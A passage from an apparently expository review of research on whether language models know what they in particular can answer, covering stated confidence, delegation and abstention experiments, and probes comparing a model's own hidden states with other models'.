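- Run enough trials with no change to measure false alarms properly. Zero in $n$ trials rules out only rates above roughly $3/n$.
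- Ask unrelated questions whose answer is no, in the same style as the real one, and ask the model about other models as well as itself.
- Add trials in which only the prompt pushes the model towards the concept.
- Score noticing a change separately from saying what changed.
- Try several wordings, including some that make it acceptable for the model to talk about its internal states, because a trained denial can hide an ability.

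## Stated confidence: knowledge of itself or of models in general

The best-known evidence that language models can assess their own knowledge comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest base models were well calibrated, but post-trained versions looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

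Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For training data, they had each model answer every question 30 times and calculated the share of correct answers. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates separated the questions it could answer from the others with an AUC of 0.86. Adding relevant text to the prompt could raise the estimate. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

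In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues warned that the model might have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. Recognising difficulty alone could produce results as good as these. Suppose there were three equally large groups of questions, which 90%, 50% and 10% of all models can answer. An average model that recognised the groups and stated those percentages as its confidence would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.86, the same as for P(IK). But its stated confidence would not distinguish the questions in the middle group that it can answer from those it can't.

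To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same size and design but were trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the 650 questions only A got right and 41% on the 826 only B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on the others. Each model therefore had some knowledge specific to itself, but this shifted its estimates by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted A's results as well as A did, while A predicted B's slightly worse than B did (AUC 0.85 against 0.87).

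P(IK) requires special training. Users normally see only the confidence a model states in its reply, which is less informative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence is mostly too high and doesn't measure the same thing as token probabilities. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the confidence that 10 models stated before answering was essentially uncorrelated with their accuracy on five datasets until the researchers fine-tuned them.

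Stated confidence can be specific to a model without reflecting self-knowledge. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on matching answers to their authors' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong, while Claude Fable 5 stated very slightly higher confidence when it was right. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to 88 out of 100 whatever the question. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88, so a confidence score was much more useful for identifying the model than for judging whether its answer was correct.

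A model's uncertainty can also indicate which problems *other* models tend to get wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded competition mathematics problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. This inconsistency correlated with the other models' error rate, on average at 0.56 for one collection of problems and 0.53 for another. Among problems the model itself had solved, the correlations were still 0.55 and 0.42. Qwen3-8B, for instance, solved a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the models failed, but it repeated its correct answer for only two of the seven rewordings. The study measured inconsistency rather than stated confidence, but it shows how much of one model's uncertainty can come from the question.

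### Twenty models judge what they can answer

Moran and Whiting tested stated confidence by asking 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could correctly answer questions from six benchmarks (standard collections of test questions). Each model gave a brief explanation and then said yes or no. Separately, it tried to answer the questions. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), legal contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). For most benchmarks, the researchers withheld some help, such as a Wikipedia passage, the answer options or a worked solution. For all but LegalBench, they also tried a version in which they told the model that it had succeeded with the help and asked whether it could have succeeded without it.

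Moran and Whiting first used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few hidden scales that could explain why many sets of answers resemble each other. Comparing yes and no answers directly would be misleading, because some models answer yes much more often than others. They assumed instead that a model answers yes when its hidden level of confidence passes its own threshold. For each pair of models, they estimated how closely these hidden levels agreed, a measure called the *tetrachoric correlation*. If one model answers yes to the easiest 90 of 100 questions and another to the easiest 40, their answers differ on 50 questions, but the tetrachoric correlation is 1 because both models rank the questions in the same order.

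A single scale accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, far more than it did after the researchers shuffled each model's answers. On these benchmarks, models largely agree about which questions are hard and differ in how hard a question must be before they say no. This description fits LegalBench less well, because the first scale accounted for 36% of the variation there and the second for 31%. The method's assumptions did not hold for mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory. A model's threshold tended to carry over from one benchmark to another, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

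#### Pairwise calibration

A shared scale doesn't explain everything, and what remains could include individual self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting tested for it with *pairwise calibration*, which measures whether two models that differ in confidence also differ in success. For each question, they subtract model B's confidence from model A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They do the same with the models' results, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Here is an invented example.

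| Question | Model A | Model B | Difference in confidence | Difference in result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, right | Yes, right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes, right | No, wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | No, wrong | Yes, right | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Yes, wrong | No, right | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | No, wrong | No, wrong | 0 | 0 |

*Kendall's tau* ($\tau$) compares the last two columns for every pair of questions. Between questions 2 and 3, for example, A has both the higher relative confidence and the better relative result on question 2, so the pair is concordant. Of the $N = 10$ pairs, $C = 5$ are concordant and $D = 2$ are discordant. The other three are ties, and Moran and Whiting used a version of $\tau$ that corrects for them. With $T_c = 2$ pairs tied in confidence and $T_r = 2$ tied in result,

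$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_c)(N-T_r)}} = \frac{5-2}{\sqrt{8 \times 8}} = 0.375.$$

If A had been right on question 4 and B wrong, $\tau$ would be 1. If differences in confidence were unrelated to differences in success, $\tau$ would be about 0.

Across all pairs of real models, the average $\tau$ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are statistically distinguishable from chance, but tiny.

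A further comparison shows that confidence was related to success. Moran and Whiting shuffled the order of the questions separately for each model, keeping each yes or no paired with its own result. This preserves each model's calibration, but the same questions are no longer hard for both models. After the shuffle, $\tau$ was significantly higher than in the real data on every benchmark except MATH. The models' confidence therefore mostly tracks difficulties that they share, which cancel out when one model's confidence is subtracted from another's.

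Differences in overall ability can explain what little is left. If model B is so weak that it says no to everything and fails everything, all of B's numbers are zero, and the differences are just A's own confidence and results. $\tau$ then measures A's ordinary calibration, which may come from difficulty alone. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, $\tau$ vanished on every benchmark except MATH.

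#### Questions that divide the models

The models' shared sense of difficulty is also rather crude. Moran and Whiting placed each question on the main scale of confidence and on a matching scale of actual performance, and correlated the two. They then removed the questions that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of models answered correctly, and those on which models were equally unanimous in their confidence. These are the correlations for confidence stated before answering:

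| Benchmark | All questions | Questions that divide the models |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Removing extreme cases weakens almost any correlation, so the fall is partly a statistical effect. But the remaining correlations are low. Even the 0.23 on SQuAD means that confidence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in performance. The one clear exception came when the researchers asked the models afterwards whether they could have solved a MATH problem without help. That correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34.

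#### A model's own confidence against the average

Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model predicts its own results better than models in general do. For each benchmark they chose one or two models with typical scores, asked the confidence question 20 times at temperature 1, and used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single yes-or-no answers. As a third predictor, they trained a simple classifier on which questions the model had got right, using features of the question and of the model's explanation of its confidence, such as length and the number of hedging words.

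| AUC for predicting the model's results | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

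The average predicted better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven cases and tied in the other. This resembles a test of self-advantage but is harsher, because averaging many opinions removes much of the noise in each one. The average could therefore do better even if the model's own confidence contained some private knowledge. A fairer test would add the model's own confidence to the average and check whether the prediction improves.

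The text classifier beat the model's own confidence in four of the seven cases, so the models' explanations contain clues that their yes or no doesn't. For example, longer explanations tended to go with wrong answers. These clues, too, might only reflect difficulty.

### Solving a problem to find out whether one can

On MATH, $\tau$ stayed positive even for equally accurate models, and it exceeded 0.3 for several pairs. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one *reasoning model*, trained to work through problems step by step before answering, and one model without that training. The median $\tau$ for these pairs was 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first and based their answer on the attempt. Moran and Whiting detected these attempts automatically by looking for at least three of five signs: phrases such as "which gives",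 mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps and a length of over 120 words.

Moran and Whiting's definition of metacognition excludes working through the problem. But what a model learns by doing so is arguably self-knowledge in a broader sense. Someone who finds out whether they can swim across a lake by trying it learns something about themselves, not just about how hard lakes are to cross. Similarly, a model's attempt is evidence about that model, and the result would help a user decide whether to trust it.

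But anyone who reads the attempt can judge it, so the knowledge isn't privileged. Making the attempt also takes about as much work as answering the question. An attempt helps less with facts than with mathematics. A model that tries to recall an obscure birthday may produce a plausible date whether or not it knows the real one.

The results also cast doubt on how much the attempts revealed about individual models. If each reasoning model had learned which problems it in particular could solve, $\tau$ should also have been positive for pairs of reasoning models, but it was not statistically significant. The attempts may mainly have identified problems that reasoning models can solve and others can't, which is knowledge about a type of model. The reasoning models may also have disagreed on too few problems for an effect to show.

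### What yes-or-no answers can miss

Moran and Whiting found no sign of substantial individual self-knowledge, but their method could have missed a small amount. A yes can mean anything from a slight inclination to near certainty, so two models with very different confidence can give the same answer. Similarly, at temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer yes 55% of the time gives the same reply as one that always would. The 20 repeated answers recover some of this detail, but Moran and Whiting collected them for only a few models and didn't use them to calculate $\tau$. An average over all pairs could also hide one or two models with unusually good self-knowledge.

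The two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared differed by only 5 to 7 points on the questions that divided them. Differences of that size would rarely turn a yes into a no, so the two studies are compatible, particularly since Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to make the estimates.

### Acting on confidence

A model might use knowledge about itself that it fails to put into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't state their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

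In Ackerman's *Delegate Game*, a model first sees 50 questions and learns which of them a fictional teammate answered correctly. For each new question, it can answer or pass the question to the teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. Ackerman had already asked the model all the questions outside the game and could therefore check whether it passed on the ones it couldn't answer. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Ackerman also converted each set into the other format.

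The results initially seemed to depend heavily on the questions. In an interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, 8 of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA's science questions, but only 2 did on SimpleQA's factual questions. Several of the models that failed on SimpleQA succeeded when given answer options, and models did considerably worse on GPQA when the options were removed. Much of this variation came from models delegating too often or too rarely, or answering differently in the game than they had before it.

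Ackerman's later analysis of 17 models measured how well a model's decision to answer matched its earlier success, after controlling for clues such as topic and question length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed a significant correlation on all four sets of questions. Neither the subject nor the format made a statistically significant difference. Decisions matched the models' earlier uncertainty somewhat better, and the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

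Models also followed misleading clues. Several passed more often on questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Ackerman tried to remove the influence of general difficulty by using human ratings and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. But questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for language models, and Ackerman didn't control for how other models had done. A model could therefore produce all of these results by passing on questions that language models usually get wrong. The Delegate Game is evidence that models act on an estimate of their chances of answering correctly, but not that the estimate is specific to each model.

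Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show that confidence directly influences whether a model answers a question. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. When they added the option of not answering, GPT-4o took it 57% of the time, more often where its earlier confidence had been low. It answered 69% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 64% of the full set. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening or weakening a direction in the hidden states associated with confidence varied the rate of not answering between 7% and 67%.

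Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its decisions far better than question difficulty did. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Without a measure of difficulty for other models, the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o's confidence reflects knowledge of itself in particular or only of what models in general find hard.

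#### Avoiding one's own earlier answer

Ackerman's *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model knows what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before, with its earlier answer blanked out. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. Any change in the prompt can change an answer, so in a control version Ackerman says only that the response was lost. The score is

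$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in the game} - \text{change rate in the control}}{100\% - \text{change rate in the control}}.$$

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game has a lift of 30/80, or 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

Ackerman examined 12 models more closely on multiple-choice questions. Nine had a significant lift on the science questions and ten on the factual ones. Some of them could have achieved this by guessing, by choosing implausible options or by answering more randomly. Ackerman's checks found no support for these explanations in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of questions, or in a fourth model on the science questions. According to the interim report, when GPT-4o changed its answer, it switched to its original second choice 73% of the time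 on factual questions and 44% of the time on science questions. Picking at random from the other three options would give 33%.

Ackerman found that the models changed their answers more often when they had originally been unsure. This counts against the idea that the models predicted their answers, because a model that can do so should find the ones it was sure of easiest to avoid.

The game also lacks a comparison with other models. Models often favour the same answer, even when it is wrong, so a model could avoid its own earlier choice by avoiding the one most models would make. If Claude were as good as GPT-4o at avoiding GPT-4o's earlier answers, general knowledge would be enough to explain the result.

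### Predicting success on programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. They switched off step-by-step reasoning so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. All the models overestimated how many tasks they would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. Larger and newer models generally weren't better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

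Working on a task should give a model evidence about its own ability, as with the mathematics problems that reasoning models solved on the spot. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 longer software tasks by asking ten models for a new estimate after every step. Only four models told their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

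In another experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it failed, and the models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out. They all remained overconfident, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the jobs, which raised its profits. It did not get better at recognising which jobs it could do.

This experiment couldn't have detected knowledge specific to one model. To give every model an even chance on each job, Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 tasks that all of the original models had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed. A model that knew exactly what models in general can do, and nothing about itself, could have made the maximum profit. This selection left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are the ones that could reveal self-knowledge. They had already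 collected each model's estimates and results for these tasks in their first experiment, but they didn't report whether a model's estimates matched its own results better than another model's estimates did.

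## Whether internal states reveal what one model in particular knows

A model's stated confidence mostly reflects what models in general find hard. But a model could compute something more specific about its own chances of answering correctly without stating it, and researchers can look for this with probes on its hidden states. Such probes do predict whether a model will be right, often before it has written anything.

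These predictions have the same ambiguity as stated confidence, because a hidden state contains information about the question as well as the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways a probe can exploit the question. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the probe can predict failures by detecting history questions. It can also learn that models often get two-option questions right by luck, or pick up on errors in the answer key. For example, if the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the probe can learn to expect failure on questions of that type. Seo and colleagues estimate how well a probe could do from the question alone and subtract this from its score. They conclude that existing methods rely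 heavily on the question.

Hidden states contain information about general difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probes on models with about 70 billion parameters predicted how hard competition mathematics problems are for people, with a correlation of 0.88. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes to predict human difficulty (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64) on the same kind of problem. The probes still predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, better than the human ratings did. But a problem that people find hard and GPT-OSS finds easy may be easy for other models too, so researchers have to compare a signal with other models to find out whether it is particular to one.

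### Models trained to predict each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They recorded which questions each model answered correctly in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 of these results from a target model, which was either itself or the other model. On about 3,500 new questions, the fine-tuned model estimated the probability that the target's answer was correct. One version was given only the question, and the other was also given the target's answer.

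| Predictor | Target | AUC, question only | AUC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were correct much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it detect wrong answers more often. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU right, compared with 78.3% for Llama. When the answers were hidden, most of this advantage disappeared, and each model predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

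They base this mainly on accuracy. Given only the question, Qwen predicted its own results with 83.1% accuracy and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. However, a predictor that always expected Qwen to be right would do just as well. The AUC is more informative, and it is consistent with a small effect. Qwen's self-advantage is 0.031 and Llama's is −0.006, for an average of about 0.01. Chance could produce a difference of that size in a test of this length.

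Fine-tuning might also have overwritten some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models without any training. The strongest predictor again did best, whichever model was the target. Qwen3-8B predicted Mistral-7B's results with an AUC of 0.84, while Mistral-7B predicted its own with an AUC of 0.63.

They also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's results better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.835. The eight-model copy had eight times as many examples, and both copies had access to the answers, so this doesn't show that a model's own record is useless. But much of what the copy learned from one model clearly applied to the others. In a related version, leaving out the target model's name lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 76.3%.

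### How agreement hides a private signal

All of these comparisons used every question in the test set, including the many that both models get right or both get wrong. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this can hide real self-knowledge. They describe a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}.$$

The public part is what any model can extract from the question, such as its topic and the names in it. The private part concerns the model itself, such as whether it has retrieved a relevant fact from memory. Nobody can separate the two directly, so Ashuach and colleagues compare probes. A *self-probe* predicts a model's results from that model's own hidden states. An *external probe* predicts the same results from another model's hidden states for the same question. The *premium gap* is the self-probe's AUC minus that of the best external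 probe. It is a self-advantage computed with probes instead of the models' own predictions.

Ashuach and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three sets of questions tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). They probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUC over those layers.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its results better than another model's hidden states did. For factual questions, another model's hidden states predicted Llama's and Qwen's results about as well as their own did. Gemma's hidden states did have an advantage in predicting Gemma's results, but they also predicted the other models' results well, so they may simply represent questions better. In mathematics, none of the three models' own hidden states had an advantage.

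The null result could mean that the hidden states contain no private signal, or that agreement between models hides it. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 550, both are wrong on 250, and only one is right on the remaining 200. Using A's results to predict B's would be correct on 800 questions, or 80%, without any knowledge of B, but it would be correct on 0% of the 200 disagreements.

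Suppose a probe on A's hidden states detects A's results perfectly, while a probe on B's hidden states detects B's results imperfectly.

| Predicting B's results | 800 agreements | 200 disagreements | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on A's hidden states | 800 correct | 0 correct | 80% |
| Probe on B's hidden states | 660 correct | 120 correct | 78% |

The full test set favours A's hidden states, even though only B's contain anything specific to B.

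The models in the study agreed about as often as those in the example, on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Some of this agreement is coincidence, since two models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of questions even if their successes were unrelated. Models can also be confident in the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same wrong answers to some difficult science questions, with average confidence of about 0.85 and 0.78. There were only 12 such questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

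Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one of the two models answered correctly and the other didn't. They still trained the probes on all questions. Within the subset, A is always wrong when B is right, so a probe trained only on those questions could predict whether B was right by detecting whether A was right and reversing the result. The subsets contained about 1,600 to 2,300 of TriviaQA's 10,000 questions, but only 142 to 216 of GSM1K's 1,000.

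### An advantage for facts but not for mathematics

On the disagreement subsets, the self-probes beat the external probes for all three models on all three factual collections, and every difference was statistically significant. The self-probes had no such advantage in mathematics. Replacing the logistic regressions with small neural networks, which are more flexible, gave the same pattern.

Ashuach and colleagues then added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a model to predict and as a source of hidden states for predicting the others. These are the premium gaps on the disagreement subsets with that model included. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

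| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The advantage is statistically significant for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On Mintaka, three models have gaps of similar size but only Llama's is significant, and Qwen-3-32B has no advantage.

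On factual questions, a model's own hidden states are no better than another model's in the early layers. Their advantage becomes reliable around layers 10 to 15, about 25 to 40% of the way through the network, and then grows. For MATH, the gap stays near zero at every depth. For GSM1K, the external probes do better at most depths, but this result could be unreliable because there are so few disagreements.

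Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the contrast comes from memory. A model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and different models learn different facts. The relevant signal should then build up as the model retrieves information, which fits the growth across layers. But the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mainly on its structure, which any model can represent.

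Another of their experiments shows how much the prediction depends on familiarity. They reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, preceded by "This text discusses", and trained probes on the hidden states for that text. The probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual collections. They kept 76% on MATH, perhaps because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate how advanced a problem is. On GSM1K, where the nouns are things like savings accounts, performance fell to chance. However, familiarity isn't necessarily specific to one model, since a famous name is familiar to all of them.

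Timing could also explain the difference in results between facts and mathematics. The models wrote at most 32 tokens for a factual answer but up to 2,048 for a mathematical solution, and the probes used only the hidden state at the end of the question. A model may make its characteristic mistakes halfway through a calculation, too late for a probe on the question to detect them.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Once the researcher had accounted for difficulty, a model's hidden states early in its reasoning added little to predictions of success across questions. But they could still help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, where difficulty is identical. The hidden states therefore carry information about the attempt as well as the question. Without another model's hidden states for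 comparison, it isn't clear whether any of this information is specific to the model.

#### Signals that appear once a model starts answering

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, made the comparison with other models both before and after the models began to answer. They tested models that accept images, and asked about kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, instead of single questions. Before the models began to answer, probes on three models' hidden states revealed no more about a model's weaknesses than probes on other models' hidden states did. The probes had only 31 kinds of task to learn from, so they could easily have missed something.

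Kim and Moon then had 26 open models answer five questions from each of 11 kinds of task and recorded the average probability each model assigned to its own answers. To remove the effect of difficulty shared across models, they calculated how far each model's accuracy on each kind of task differed from what the other models' average would predict. They did the same for the answer probabilities and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation averaged 0.26 and was positive for 23 of the 26 models. When they substituted another model's answer probabilities, the average was −0.01. With all the questions instead of five per kind, the correlation was 0.36 for the open models, 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna.

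This is good evidence of a model-specific signal, and it comes from much newer models than those Ashuach and colleagues used. The signal has limited practical value so far. Kim and Moon used the answer probabilities to decide which kinds of task to send to a stronger system. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1, using the open models' probabilities scored 0.22, while using the average accuracy of other models scored 0.84. Most of what makes a task hard for one model also makes it hard for the others.

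### How large the factual advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This isn't five percentage points of accuracy. It is the share of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{external}}}.$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance. The distance is therefore 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, so the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation gives self-probe scores of roughly 0.49 to 0.57 across the factual results, including those for the larger model, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on the full test sets. At the best single layer, the gap reaches 0.08 in one case, but the self-probes still score only about 0.53 to 0.61. A user would learn very little from such a probe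 about which of two disagreeing models to trust.

Low scores are unsurprising here. Ashuach and colleagues note that models tend to be uncertain about the questions they disagree on, so their successes are harder to predict. Some disagreements will also be impossible for any probe to predict well, because they come from lucky guesses or from the automatic marking, which counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted form of the answer.

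The disagreement subset also disadvantages external probes. If A's hidden states contain a private signal about A, a probe trained on them to predict B's success will use that signal, because A and B usually succeed together. When A and B disagree, the signal always favors the wrong prediction. Some of the premium gap may therefore arise because A's signal misleads the external probe, and not because B's hidden states are informative about B. Consistent with this, several external probes scored slightly below 0.5. The gap would still be evidence of private information, since the probe could be misled this way only if A's hidden states contained something specific to A. But it would overstate how well a model's own hidden states predict its results.

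Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the disagreement questions are unusual in a way that favours self-probes. They reply that unusual questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell much more. But a misleading private signal would also make the external probes' performance fall more, so the unequal drop can't rule out some effect of the unusual questions. A third model would make a better comparison. On the questions that divide A and B, model C need not be wrong when B is right, so a probe on C's hidden states would not have the same built-in disadvantage.

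Another limitation is that even Qwen-3-32B is small compared with the leading models of 2026, whose hidden states outsiders can't examine. Larger models might store more individual facts, which would strengthen a private signal, but they might also learn the same facts as each other, which would leave fewer disagreements.

The subset also leaves out many beliefs that differ between models, because it compares whether two models are correct rather than what they answer. Three chatbots gave three different wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, and this comparison would count them as agreeing. The experiment therefore tests for signs that one model knows something another doesn't. It doesn't test whether a model's hidden states reveal that its false beliefs are particular to it.

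### Retrieval is not truth

A signal that depends on memory may show only that a model has retrieved something, true or false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes mainly detect this kind of retrieval. They distinguish two kinds of factual error. A model may say that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland although it has learned nothing about her. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, drawing on a real association in its memory, because the two names often occur together in its training text.

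To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues prevented the model from using its representation of the person's name when it produced the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it was not. Of Llama-3-8B's answers to 12,293 questions, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

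| AUC for separating correct answers from errors, Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral-7B gave similar results. The sorting method explains part of the contrast, because it defines unassociated errors by their weak dependence on the subject, which is likely to show up in the hidden states. The probe also did better than chance on associated errors, so hidden states may contain some information about truth. But the difference affects how well a model can be trained to decline questions it would get wrong. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to do this, it declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. With similar training on associated errors, it declined only 33%.

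Associated errors are also more common on familiar subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular, while unassociated errors rose from 34% to 94%. A probe that detects missing knowledge will therefore work best on obscure questions and miss many errors about well-known people.

This doesn't contradict the factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. Whether a model has retrieved something is a fact about that model, and it often predicts whether the answer will be correct. Failed retrieval suggests that the model is guessing, and other models may well guess differently. Successful retrieval is less informative, because a probe that detects it doesn't show whether the association with Chicago is particular to Llama or common to most models.

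Probes trained to detect correct answers may also detect whether the model believes those answers are correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer each mathematics or film question eight times. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The model sometimes confidently rejected its right answer or endorsed its wrong one.

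Lu then computed a direction from the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, without using the model's opinions. In cases where opinion and truth conflicted, a direction computed on one subject and tested on the other ranked the wrong answers the model endorsed above the right answers it rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons. These are selected cases, and the study doesn't estimate how common they are in normal use. They suggest that, when applied to a new subject, such a direction tracks what the model accepts more closely than what is true. But the study didn't compare other models' hidden states, so the direction could reflect opinions that most models would share.

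## Whether a model predicts and explains its own behaviour better than another model can

A model's hidden states contain some information about what that particular model knows, but extracting it takes a trained probe. A model that could use this information itself might be able to predict its own behaviour. Researchers have tested this mostly on habits, such as which word a model will choose, because models can differ in their habits even when there is no right answer.

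### Predicting a reply without giving it

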